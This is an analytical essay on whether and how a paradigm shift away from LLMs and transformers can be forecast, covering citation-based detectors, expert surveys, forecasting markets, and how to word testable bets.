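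Li, Lin and Wu also compared 2,461 pairs of versions of the same work, such as a conference paper and the later journal article. When the second version's references were more unusual, disruption fell. This rules out the explanation that some scientists write novel papers and others write disruptive ones. However, revised papers often have longer reference lists (one went from 11 references to 47). Each added reference gives later papers another chance to cite both the paper and something it references, so some of the fall may come from how disruption is calculated. The main correlation still held with a different measure of novelty, based on how many areas of knowledge a paper draws on.

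Using an index of displacement to show that breakthroughs displace earlier work is somewhat circular. Li, Lin and Wu partly avoid this by using the opinions of 20 researchers, who had nominated 190 papers as either disruptive or consolidating. The disruptive papers averaged 0.21 on the index and the consolidating ones −0.011. But the researchers had been told to look for departures from earlier work, so this is better evidence that the index measures displacement than that all breakthroughs come from displacement.

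For AI, the conclusion depends on how a shift is defined. If it means one method replacing another, concept networks mostly detect the wrong event. A forecaster would do better to look for two methods that do the same job, where one is gaining papers and the other is losing them. The second of Maillart's models predicts how many papers will link a pair of concepts, so it could perhaps be adapted to this, but nobody seems to have tried.

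### How many alarms would be false?

Even a detector that looked for the right event would be unreliable, because papers that start a shift are so rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one paper in 10,000 starts a shift, and that a detector catches 90% of those papers but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of a million papers, 100 start a shift, and the detector catches 90 of them. It also wrongly flags 49,995 of the other 999,900. So 90 of its 50,085 alarms are correct, or about one in 556.

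This imaginary detector would have an AUC of at least 92.5%, about as good as the published models for predicting links. For half of its alarms to be correct, its false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.009%.

One in 10,000 is also a generous estimate. For *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) collected about 42,800 machine-learning papers from an 18-month period, or roughly 28,500 a year. At one in 10,000, nearly three papers a year would start a paradigm shift. If a shift comes once a decade, the proportion is closer to one in 285,000, and the detector would be right about once in 15,800 alarms.

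If detectors made unrelated mistakes, adding a second one just as good as the first would raise the chance that a paper they all flag is the right one from 0.2% to about 3%, and a third would raise it to 37%. In practice, measures that all use citations and keywords tend to be wrong about the same papers. A single detector could still be useful to someone with time to read, since it would remove 95% of the papers and lose only a tenth of the ones that matter.

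It would be much less useful for estimating whether a shift is coming at all. With 28,500 papers a year, it would raise about 1,400 false alarms annually whether or not a shift was under way, so one more alarm would hardly be noticeable.

### The transformer's first year

The transformer shows how a shift can first appear in the research literature. Researchers, most of them at Google, introduced it in June 2017 in *Attention Is All You Need*, a paper about machine translation. On a standard English-to-German test, their system scored 28.4 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with human translations. The best earlier systems, including those that combined several models, scored more than two points lower. Training the largest transformer took three and a half days on eight graphics processors, a small fraction of the computation used by its leading rivals. The researchers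 also tested the design on grammatical parsing and said they planned to extend it to images, audio and video.

Translation researchers noticed the transformer, but they had good reasons not to call it a revolution. A month before it appeared, a team at Facebook had published a translation system that also did without recurrent networks (the family that includes LSTMs), ran much faster and beat strong LSTM systems. In April 2018, *The Best of Both Worlds*, from another Google team, reported that a recurrent network outperformed the transformer on the same tests when given some of the newer systems' training techniques. Two months later, a leading conference on language research gave a best-paper award to ELMo, a pretrained language model built from LSTMs. That same month, OpenAI released the first GPT, a pretrained transformer.

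An attentive observer in mid-2018 could therefore have inferred that recurrent networks were losing their dominance in translation, and that designs that process a whole text at once had a practical advantage. Predicting that the transformer would beat the other candidates would have been a gamble. The observer would have had even less reason to predict that it would underlie nearly all the best-known AI systems within five years.

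The methods for searching the literature would not have helped much to spot the transformer early. Translation programs already used attention before 2017, so a concept network would have contained that link, and the transformer paper's main change was to remove recurrence. Li, Lin and Wu give the paper a disruption score of 0.46, which means that at least 46% of the later papers in the calculation cite it without citing any of its references. But their data run to 2024, so the score doesn't show that the paper could have been spotted early. Their novelty measure could not score the paper properly, because it compares journals and the paper mainly cites conference proceedings. This problem would be common in AI, where researchers publish many of their most important results at conferences.

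In 2018, someone could have trained transformers and LSTMs at several sizes and compared how fast their errors fell as the models grew. That would probably have been the best early evidence of the shift. Gundlach and colleagues later found that the transformer's advantage over LSTMs grew with scale, which neither a single translation score nor citation counts could have shown.

### Can language models predict what will work?

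Running such experiments on every candidate would be expensive, so researchers have started to ask whether language models can predict the results. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could read descriptions of two ideas and tell which had done better on a set of benchmarks. Ordinary models did no better than guessing. A version of GPT-4.1 that was trained on 6,000 earlier comparisons and could look up older papers was right in 77% of 1,585 newer comparisons.

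The model also beat human experts, who voted in groups of five, by 64.4% to 48.9%. That comparison used only 45 pairs, so the difference is 29 correct answers against 22. On 35 unpublished ideas, which the model could not have seen in training, it scored 63.6%, better than chance but well below 77%.

A large model may not be necessary. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a model with only 8 billion parameters that scored 77.1% on a similar task, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. However, their main test used ideas from the same years as the training data, so it measures the ability to recognize which ideas work more than the ability to predict future research.

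People did better than a language model when the question was whether an advance would happen. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, asked six models about 4,760 scientific advances from 2024 to early 2026. The models were often good at picking the method behind an advance from a list of four. When asked whether a stated advance would occur by a given date, none got more than 52.6% right, while answering "no" every time would have scored 57%. On 100 AI-related advances, people with the same background material scored 73.0% and GPT-4o, now an old model, scored 52.5%. The people answered after many of the events had happened. They were told to skip anything they recognised, but some may have partly remembered the answers.

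The models also predicted dates a median of 4 to 26 months too late. Part of this error may come from the choice of events, all of which had happened by March 2026. Advances that took longer than anyone expected could not be in the collection, so even a well-calibrated forecaster would look too pessimistic. Wu and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to forecasting paradigms.

Scoring a model that has to propose the ideas itself is even harder. Li, Tang and colleagues gave models recent papers on a topic, asked for five ideas that researchers would pursue next, and had another model compare these with papers from the following few months. With the best method, at least one idea matched a later paper 94.9% of the time. That result came from a small model, Qwen2.5-7B; the larger GPT-4.1 scored 75.6% with the same method. The small model's ideas were broader, which made them easier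 to match. Li, Tang and colleagues also warn that a matching idea may only be an incremental continuation of existing work. For example, predicting every few months that researchers will make reasoning models more efficient would nearly always be correct without ever predicting a shift.

The most practical results so far come from Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*. They assembled 2,653 real experiments, which had used about 172,000 hours of computation on high-end chips, and asked a model to predict how much each change would improve a given system. They then compared the predicted ranking of the changes with the true one, where a score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.51 without help and 0.77 when it could read the records of earlier experiments on the same system. Records from other systems helped less,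 raising the average from 0.63 to 0.73 in a separate test.

Variants of a training method called Muon had mostly improved other systems, so a simple statistical program using such records predicted that one would improve a small language model called Nanochat. The variant made Nanochat worse because Nanochat already used Muon. Claude, without any records, predicted the loss almost exactly. Past results mislead when the starting point differs, and a replacement for the transformer would change the starting point for nearly everything.

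Wang and colleagues tested some changes to model architecture, but these all modified an existing system, and the language models they pretrained had fewer than 200 million parameters. A laboratory that used these predictions to choose its experiments would find small improvements faster, but it might also reject an untested new design whose advantage appears only at a larger scale.

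## What probabilities have researchers and forecasters given?

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed its community, and 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. A few months earlier, half the forecasters on the website Metaculus were at least 95% sure that deep learning would be the basis of the first AGI. Both groups could be right, because they were answering different questions.

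### Four probabilities

Forecasts about a paradigm shift usually concern one of these:

- the chance of a shift by a certain date, whatever it leads to
- the chance that AGI needs a shift, however long that takes
- the chance that AGI came through a shift, given that it arrived by a certain date
- the chance of AGI by a certain date if current methods stall

An illustrative forecast for 2035 shows how the chance of a paradigm shift and the chance of AGI are linked. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that AGI needs a shift, in which case current methods will stall before reaching it. If they stall, the forecaster sees a 60% chance of a shift by 2035, and a one-in-three chance that such a shift leads to AGI by then. If AGI doesn't need a shift, the forecaster gives LLMs a 55% chance of reaching it by 2035 and sees a 30% chance of a shift that only makes AI cheaper to run.

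AGI then has a 22% chance of arriving through LLMs (0.4 × 0.55) and a 12% chance through a shift (0.6 × 0.6 × 1/3), or 34% in all.

| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Will there be a shift by 2035? | 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 | 48% |
| Does AGI need a shift? | Assumed | 60% |
| If AGI arrives by 2035, did it come through a shift? | 0.12 / 0.34 | 35% |
| If current methods stall, will AGI arrive by 2035? | 0.6 × 1/3 | 20% |

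This forecaster thinks AGI probably needs a paradigm shift, but also that if AGI arrives by 2035, LLMs will probably have led to it. These views are consistent because finding a new approach takes time, so an early AGI would be evidence that no new approach was needed.

If the chance that AGI needs a paradigm shift rises from 60% to 80%, the chance of AGI by 2035 falls only from 34% to 27%. That supports the argument on Astral Codex Ten that needing a new paradigm doesn't by itself make AGI remote. The conclusion depends on the 20% chance of AGI arriving after a stall, though. If that chance were only 2%, the same change would lower the chance of AGI by 2035 from 23% to 13%.

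The example is also too simple in treating a stall as proof that AGI needs a shift. Progress could stall because money or chips ran out, and a shortage of money would also slow the search for alternatives.

### Greenblatt's estimates

In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt thought it about 65% likely that, if AGI arrives before 2035, LLMs "basically scaled" to it and were the key paradigm. He included LLMs further trained with reinforcement learning on long tasks. He said he had not thought the 65% through carefully, though he found it hard to imagine going above 90% or below 30%. He also gave around a 20% chance of AGI within the next decade if progress fizzles. The illustrative forecast reproduces both the 65% and the 20%, but other assumptions would too, so these two numbers don't determine his overall forecast.

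By AGI, Greenblatt meant the full automation of AI research. He gave the same route only about a 30% chance of leading to superintelligence, and was even less sure of that estimate. The two estimates are consistent if LLMs automate AI research and the automated researchers then find a better approach. Whether the current paradigm is sufficient therefore depends on which milestone the forecaster means.

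Another of his estimates is close to a forecast of a shift under the capability definition. He gave about a 10% chance of a sudden jump in capability before AI can fully automate AI research, and about a 20% chance of one at any time before very advanced superintelligence. The jump would have to equal at least two years of ordinary progress, perhaps a 400-fold increase in effective compute. At the tenfold yearly growth that Genewein and colleagues project, a 400-fold increase would take 2.6 years. He tied these chances to milestones instead of years, so turning them into a probability for 2035 would also require forecasting when the milestones will be reached.

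One reader replied that 2035 was too late a cut-off and suggested 2030 or 2032. The reader argued that by then, computing power can't keep growing at its recent pace without new chip factories, and developers will have used up the easily available training text. If LLMs haven't automated AI research by that point, the reader would take it as very strong evidence that AGI needs a new paradigm.

The strength of this evidence would depend on how soon LLMs would be expected to reach AGI if they can reach it at all. In the illustrative forecast, if AGI hasn't arrived by 2035, the chance that it needs a paradigm shift rises from 60% to 73%. This assumes that LLMs, if they can reach AGI, have a 55% chance of doing so by then. If that chance were 90%, the 73% would become 92%. People who expect fast progress from LLMs should therefore change their minds the most if it doesn't happen.

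The 20% figure came from a separate exchange. A critic complained that everyone seemed to expect AGI within a decade or so even if the current wave of progress fizzled, and suspected that people were repeating this without having checked it. Greenblatt replied that he did not expect it either, and that he had been defending a probability of roughly 20%, depending on the kind of fizzle. The critic then doubted that they disagreed. Much of the apparent dispute had been about whether "AGI could still come soon" meant a 20% chance or a more than 50% chance.

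### What AI researchers think about scaling

AAAI's survey is the source most often cited for the claim that experts expect a new paradigm. Of its 475 respondents, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. About a fifth were students. Respondents rated how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, and 76% chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, mentions only language models, but the question covered all current approaches.

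The 76% is a share of respondents, not a 76% chance that AGI needs a shift. For example, if those respondents gave scaling a 25% chance on average and everyone else gave it 70%, the whole group's average would be 36%. If the two figures were 5% and 50%, the average would be 16%. The published result fits either case. It also isn't tied to a date, and "scaling up" can be read in different ways. Someone who expected LLMs to reach AGI with better memory and a new training stage could reasonably have answered "unlikely".

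Respondents also chose which themes to answer. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning, 36% those on *AI Perception vs. Reality*, and 31% those on embodied AI, which gives systems a physical body. If the share who answered the AGI questions was in the same range, the 76% figure is based on answers from about 150 to 260 people.

The answers on reasoning are a better sign that some researchers expect a replacement. Nearly 62% thought that at least half the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, which would be a large change from today's systems. However, the sample may lean toward symbolic methods, because 79% of respondents on that theme said it was relevant to their own research, and these methods have a long history in research on reasoning. AAAI warns about this kind of self-selection in its chapter on embodied AI.

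### Forecasting sites

The Metaculus figure comes from Barnett's *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?*, which had 267 forecasters in late 2024. Their median was 95% and their mean about 85%. The less confident half must therefore have averaged between 70% and 75%, so a substantial minority had real doubts.

Even if every forecaster were 95% sure that the first AGI will use deep learning, we would learn little about how likely most of the shifts people discuss are. Deep learning includes state-space models, LeCun's world models and nearly any other large network that someone might train in place of a transformer. A forecaster could be certain both that the first AGI will use deep learning and that it won't be an LLM, which is roughly LeCun's position.

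*When will the next paradigm in LLMs (after reasoning) be released?*, a play-money market on Manifold, had the opposite problem. Its prices have implied about a 74% chance of a new paradigm before 2027. But its examples of a large enough breakthrough included an "autonomous agent API", a service that lets customers' software run AI agents, and a company could offer one without replacing anything in the model. The market's creator called it "a fuzzy question", and it is weak evidence even for the small kind of change it covers.

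### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys more than 300 AI experts and about 60 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a round held from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panelists estimated the probability that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists.

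The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI will happen. If it does, the median estimate was a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. Multiplying the medians gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25) and 40% by 2050. The 2039 figure is about the same as Greenblatt's probability of AGI within a decade of 2025 after a fizzle, although the panel's definition of AGI may be stricter than his.

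The institute also asked what would enable or block AGI by 2040, the closest it came to asking about a paradigm shift. Its published highlights include no probability for any particular route to AGI.

Panelists' forecasts on another question depended partly on whether they thought AI would need a new paradigm, although they weren't asked about this. The median expert in 2025 gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. Most of those with high forecasts thought that improved LLMs would be enough, especially with tools for checking proofs. Those with low forecasts often said that LLMs could not do it in principle, and several called for entirely new architectures. The hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI's model produced in 2026 support the first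 group's view.

An earlier question gave panelists three scenarios for 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objects that even the slow one describes "either nearly AGI or AGI outright". That seems exaggerated, since factory robots in the slow scenario still do repetitive tasks that need little adaptability. But the complaint is reasonable. A panelist who expected LLMs to stall in 2027 had no matching scenario to choose, so the survey can't be used to estimate how many experts expect a stall.

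### Two older surveys

In November 2020, well before ChatGPT, LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, asked its readers to give probabilities for three mutually exclusive routes to AGI: deep learning "with small variations", one to three more insights on the level of deep learning, or more than three such insights. The example of small variations was "GPT-N + RL + scaling", meaning a later GPT with reinforcement learning and more computation. That describes the reasoning models of 2024 quite well, so by the survey's standard they did not count as a new insight on the level of deep learning.

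Readers had trouble with that standard. One was surprised that so many people seemed to think AGI needed more insights as large as deep learning. Another asked what would qualify, and suggested that reinforcement learning and the first artificial neuron would, but a solution to adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool a network) would not. Two people could both answer 50% while imagining very different discoveries. The answers also weren't independent, because each reader could see what the others had predicted.

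In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed researchers in four groups, including the most-cited authors in AI, and received 170 replies. They asked which approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, and respondents could choose more than one. Roughly a third chose methods "currently completely unknown". About 40% chose artificial neural networks, and a larger share chose cognitive science.

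AlexNet won the ImageNet contest while that survey was under way. The survey listed the approach that would dominate the next decade, but most respondents didn't tick it. Respondents could tick "unknown" alongside other boxes, so the answers don't give a probability that the winning method was missing from the list. They do suggest that experts can be right to expect a change and still overlook a listed candidate.

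### Predictions with dates

Prominent critics have often said that LLMs will not lead to human-level AI, but they have seldom given a date by which another approach will. Live Science's *AGI could now arrive as early as 2026* reports that in October 2024 LeCun called transformer-based approaches incompatible with human-level intelligence. Only the arrival of human-level AI built on transformers could show that claim to be wrong.

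The table lists some better-known predictions, including those of Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence.

| Who and when | Prediction | Due | Result by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus, early 2024 | No massive advance in 2024, with GPT-5 absent or disappointing | End of 2024 | GPT-5 came in 2025, but reasoning models came in 2024 |
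| Sutskever, December 2024 | Pretraining as we know it will end | No date | Developers still begin with pretraining |
| LeCun, January 2025 | A new paradigm will replace LLMs within three to five years | 2028 to 2030 | Not yet due |
| Hassabis, 2025 | AGI in five to ten years, perhaps after one or two more breakthroughs | 2030 to 2035 | Not yet due |
| Sutskever, November 2025 | Systems that learn as people do in 5 to 20 years, with methods that nobody has yet | 2030 to 2045 | Not yet due |

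Only Marcus's prediction can be checked so far, and it was about a slowdown, not a replacement. He was right about GPT-5 but probably wrong that there would be no massive advance, since the move to reasoning models helped about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining computation.

LeCun's prediction is the most useful of the rest because he said both what will be replaced and when. It is also bold, since he spoke as if a large shift were nearly certain within five years, while the clusters of landmarks since 2010 suggest about a 29% chance of one in any three years. Hassabis's prediction is harder to score because, if AGI arrives in 2032, people could argue for years about whether continual learning was one of the breakthroughs he predicted or an ordinary improvement.

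Claims about what LLMs can never do go back further, and they have often been wrong. Carlini (2025), a computer security researcher, writes in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* that around 2021 he was fairly certain that training a model to predict the next word would not produce coherent answers longer than a few paragraphs, or any internal model of the world. It has since produced both. He still believes that something fundamental will stop LLMs from improving exponentially, but admits he has no idea what.

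Optimistic forecasts have also been badly wrong. Carlini recalls that in the 1970s Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, expected a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. Recently, experts have more often underestimated the pace of progress. In spring 2026, the median expert in a Forecasting Research Institute survey expected the best model at the end of the year to complete 3.4-hour software tasks 80% of the time. METR already listed a model at 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

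Carlini's essay also shows that people can mean different things by a "paradigm shift". He describes one future in which LLMs keep getting better and cheaper without any "fundamental paradigm shift that upends the world order". For him, a shift would mean that LLMs succeed spectacularly, while for LeCun it would mean that something replaces them. An LLM enthusiast and a sceptic could therefore both answer yes when asked whether to expect a paradigm shift by 2030, even though they expect different outcomes.

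### Who answers, and what they stand to gain

Most of AAAI's respondents were academics. Few universities can afford to train a leading LLM, so academics who hope to make an important contribution have a reason to think that scale isn't enough. Researchers at AI companies see unreleased results, which should make them better informed, but many own shares whose value depends on LLMs. Carlini mentions that he was about to join Anthropic when he wrote his essay. LeCun left Meta to found a company that works on world models.

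The forecasts may still be right despite such interests. People who believe in an approach tend to work on it, so the belief may have come before the interest. But because of these interests, adding more experts from the same kind of workplace won't make a survey much more reliable. Forecasters on Metaculus have less at stake in any approach, but they also have less to lose from a careless answer to a question that may stay open for decades.

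Steven Byrnes guesses that over 95% of people in the AI safety community see LLMs as being on a smooth path to superintelligence, a view he doesn't share. He says that when asked directly, they agree that important changes in algorithms might come first, but they answer every other question about the future as if no such change will happen. If he is right, their stated probability of a shift may be reasonable but has little influence on their forecasts of AGI.

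*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that, across all its questions, about half the variation in expert forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. If the two halves are equal variances, the spread of the whole group's forecasts is about 1.4 (√2) times as wide as a typical expert's own range. A reader who adopts one expert's range, even a carefully drawn one, will be overconfident.

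### Agreeing that something is missing

Like the argument from weaknesses, results such as AAAI's 76% support only the first of several steps towards a shift, though many people quote them as forecasts of one. People who agree on the first step can differ on the rest. Suppose two researchers both give an 85% chance that current methods need something more. One gives a 50% chance that this means replacing a central part and, if it does, a 40% chance that leading laboratories replace it by 2035, which makes the chance of a shift by this route 17%. The other gives those two steps 20% and 25%, which makes it about 4%.

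Forecasts that the missing ideas will arrive are just as hard to convert. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, a 2023 entry in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, starts with a 60% chance that all the fundamental algorithmic improvements AGI needs will come in time, then multiplies this by nine other factors to reach its estimate. One reader asked what exactly the 60% covered, since a later factor also allowed for algorithms that turn out to be too slow.

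Even without that overlap, the 60% combines two cases. Either AGI needs no new fundamental idea, or it needs some and researchers find them. Someone who gives the first case 40% must give researchers a one-in-three chance of finding any missing ideas by 2043, because 0.4 + 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.6. Someone who gives the first case 10% must put the chance of finding them at about 56%. Both would report 60%, although the second person thinks such a discovery is far more likely.

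## How can a paradigm-shift scenario be made testable?

In 2022, AI researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush bet on how long the transformer would dominate. According to Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, Frankle wins if a "Transformer-like" model still leads on most benchmarks in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, on 1 January 2027. Rush wins if it doesn't. Few predictions about the end of LLMs have a date, and this one will be settled in less than three months.

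Rush gave his reasons in Potts's *Podcast episode* (2022). He liked S4, an early state-space model that had done well on several tasks, and he wanted to believe that a small laboratory could still invent something radically new. But he expected to lose. Anyone who trains a very large model has to plan years ahead and so avoids big changes. Chip designers may also build hardware around the transformer, which would make alternatives harder to try. The bet depends on what researchers adopt, so Rush could lose even if somebody had already found a better design.

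The terms leave some cases open. Chris Potts, the interviewer, asked about diffusion models, which produce an output by gradually removing noise instead of writing one token at a time. Developers can build them from transformer blocks, and Rush wasn't sure whether such a model would count. He said he would have to talk to Frankle.

### Why do forecasters disagree about the bet?

In Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024), will_aldred and elifland asked forecasters nearly the same question. Traders in the play-money market on Manifold have been much less confident.

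| Date | Site | Chance that transformers still lead | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Metaculus | 72% | 13 |
| August 2025 | Manifold | 56% | 126 |
| October 2025 | Metaculus | 98% | 19 |
| April 2026 | Manifold | 64% | 129 |

When fewer than 20 people answer a question, one or two newcomers can move the forecast by several points. But that probably doesn't explain most of the rise on Metaculus, because the forecast also rose on a question there with more forecasters. Barnett's *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art* asked about December 2025. In October 2024, 61 forecasters put the chance at 85%, and about a year later, 66 put it at 94%.

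The forecasts on the two questions are also inconsistent. In late 2025, Metaculus gave transformers a 98% chance of leading in January 2027 and a 94% chance of leading in December 2025. A design that leads in 2027 would almost certainly have led in 2025 as well, so the second number should have been at least as high. The questions measure the lead slightly differently, but the likelier cause is that some people made a forecast years ago and never updated it. Thin or inattentive participation can explain a gap of a few points, but it can't easily explain a gap of 34.

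Manifold's count of 129 traders includes everyone who has ever traded in the market, so it may overstate the size of the active crowd. Only three joined between the August and April readings. Anyone who bought at 64% in April would make a 56% profit by January if transformers still lead, so a trader as confident as the Metaculus forecasters had a good reason to buy. The profit would be in play money, though, and few people seem to have been watching the market.

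Uncertainty about whether hybrids count as "Transformer-like" could also explain part of the gap. Suppose everyone gives a 62% chance that an ordinary transformer will lead, 36% that a hybrid will, and 2% that something without attention will. A forecaster who counts hybrids answers 98%. One who is unsure answers 0.62 + 0.36 × c, where c is the chance that Rush and Frankle will count them. If c is 50%, the answer is 80%, which covers about half the gap. An answer of 64% requires c to be about 6%.

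That would be an odd belief, since "Transformer-like" suggests a generous reading. Rush also told one trader that a mixture of experts counts as long as the experts are transformers. Such a model sends each token to a few specialised subnetworks. When a trader asked about hybrids, only another trader replied, with an opinion.

Two smaller markets have explicit rules for hybrids. Manifold's *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?* does not count hybrids as a loss of dominance, and its traders gave transformers an 85% chance of staying dominant. Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027*, which also accepts hybrids as "transformer-like", stood at 63%. The markets had six and ten traders, respectively. Because they differ by 22 points despite similar rules and nearly the same date, thin trading is probably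 at least as important as hybrids in explaining the disagreement over the bet.

### A fuzzy question and a precise one

*When will the next paradigm in LLMs (after reasoning) be released?* is fuzzy, by its creator's own account. One trader asked how much a model would have to learn from video to qualify. Others suggested that fewer invented facts or continuously updating models might count. Each of these could be an important advance, but a trader who correctly predicted one still wouldn't know whether they had won.

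Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* has a much stricter rule. A model counts as a transformer if attention does more than half of the mixing between tokens, the process that lets one part of the input influence another. For hybrid models, the market's creator measures this by the number of parameters in the relevant layers. The market's probability fell from 51% to 44% in Manifold's February 2026 reading.

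This rule is a great improvement, but it depends on a distinction that researchers do not draw sharply. It counts linear attention as attention, and state-space layers as something else. The basic state-space update was hₜ = A·hₜ₋₁ + B·xₜ. If we keep replacing the earlier summary with its own formula, we get:

hₜ = B·xₜ + A·B·xₜ₋₁ + A²·B·xₜ₋₂ + …

This is a weighted sum over all the earlier tokens, like the result of linear attention. In newer state-space models, A and B also depend on the text, which makes these models even more similar to linear attention.

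The name given to a layer can therefore decide the question. In the hybrid model Kimi Linear, three of every four layers are linear. If those layers count as attention, attention does all the mixing. If someone called them state-space layers instead, and all the layers had equal numbers of parameters, attention would do 25% of the mixing and the model would not be a transformer. When public information leaves the matter unclear, the question's creator follows the developer's own description, so a company's marketing could determine the answer.

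### What a good question has to specify

A bet from August 2026 is a useful model, although it concerns economic growth instead of architecture. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet $60,000 that AI would bring extremely fast growth, against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if, by the end of 2033, US output per person, adjusted for inflation, rises at least 15% above its earlier peak within a year. Both sides would break even on average if the chance of this were 60/(60 + 240), or 20%, so presumably MacAskill's side thinks the chance is higher and Moll's side thinks it is lower.

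The bettors named the official data series. They chose the earlier peak as the baseline because output can also grow quickly when it recovers from a recession. If growth comes out between 14.5% and 15.5%, they will wait for the government's third estimate, and later revisions won't reopen the bet. The main thing they left unsettled was the arbiter, whom they agreed to choose later. Agreeing on an arbiter is usually easier before anyone knows which side needs a favourable ruling.

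A testable question about a paradigm shift should first name a specific component, such as the part of a model that passes information between tokens. "The transformer" is too broad because it consists of many parts, which developers have been changing since 2017. Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* instead set the threshold at a change as large as the one from recurrent networks to transformers. That comparison is easy to understand but can't be measured. It also leaves no answer for a model that is no longer recognisable as a transformer but differs from one less than a transformer differs from a recurrent network.

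The question then needs thresholds for how much of the component must be removed and how well the new system must perform. Without a performance threshold, a student's experiment would count. Manifold's *Will there be a significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture* requires a model to be clearly better than earlier LLMs in some important respect and generally on par with them at most tasks.

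One date is enough to settle a bet, but several are more informative. Manifold's *By which date will the state-of-the-art LLM use latent space to reason?* concerns models that reason by passing internal numbers back into themselves instead of writing out steps in words. Its prices were 39% by the start of 2027, 57% by the start of 2028 and 65% by the start of 2029. If the change hasn't happened by the start of 2027, the chance that it happens during 2027 is (57 − 39)/(100 − 39), or about 30%. If it hasn't happened by the start of 2028, the chance for 2028 is 8/43, or about 19%. So these traders expected the change soon or not for a long while, which a price for only one date would not have shown.

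Whoever judges the result also needs evidence, and the leading companies publish few details about their models' designs. The creator of the 2027 multimodal market will wait until the architecture is public, which may never happen. In Manifold's *Will Transformer-Based LLMs Make Up ≥75% of Parameters*, a system with an unknown parameter count resolves as "no", so traders have to forecast secrecy as well as technology. A price of 47% doesn't show how much of the doubt comes from each.

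The last requirement is a rule for mixed cases, which is where existing markets differ most. An example would be a top-ranked hybrid model with attention in one layer out of eight and state-space layers in the rest.

| Question | Would this hybrid still count as a transformer? |
|---|---|
| The Rush–Frankle bet | The terms don't settle it |
| Will the first AGI be a transformer? | No, because attention does less than half the mixing |
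| Will there be a significant advance in architecture by the end of 2026? | Probably not, because a "significant fusion" counts as new |
| Will the best multimodal model of 2027 be transformer-like? | Yes, if self-attention is still at its core |
| Will transformers lose their dominance before 2028? | Yes, because hybrids don't count as a loss |

The example is realistic, since a commenter on the market for 2026 pointed to Nvidia's Nemotron-H, which replaces 92% of its attention layers. Any of these rules would work, as long as people know which one applies before they forecast. An earlier version of the same market, *Significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture by 2027?*, required something different from "a transformer". The later version requires something different from "an auto-regressive transformer", meaning a transformer that generates one token at a time. The new wording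 makes it clearer that a diffusion model built from transformer blocks can count, but the first traders had bet on the old wording. The price fell from 46% to 27%, and nobody can tell how much of the fall came from the change in wording.

### What precision costs

A precise question can resolve correctly and still miss a paradigm shift. For example, a laboratory might keep the transformer but train it by reinforcement learning from the start, instead of pretraining it on human text. Genewein and colleagues list this as a possible true shift, but every question about attention would resolve as if nothing had changed. One trader sold his position against Frankle for a related reason. He expected researchers to stop looking for new architectures and work on reinforcement learning instead.

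A separate question about training can also miss a paradigm shift. Manifold's *Will there be a more sample-efficient pretraining algorithm than next token prediction* stood at 43% in July 2025. The new method must learn more from the same amount of data, researchers must widely accept it as better, and someone must have used it to match GPT-4. It must also be self-supervised, meaning that the training answers come from the data itself, which seems to exclude pretraining by reinforcement learning. The market on significant architectures does not cover continual learning, which the market's creator called "pretty independent" of the criteria.

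Precise criteria can also be met for the wrong reason. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus defined a crash partly by revenue, such as a quarter in which Nvidia earns less than $8.5 billion from data centres. Marcus gave Remmelt about a 4% chance of winning, mostly because one of the companies they had chosen might collapse through fraud or internal turmoil, which could meet the criteria without a market crash.

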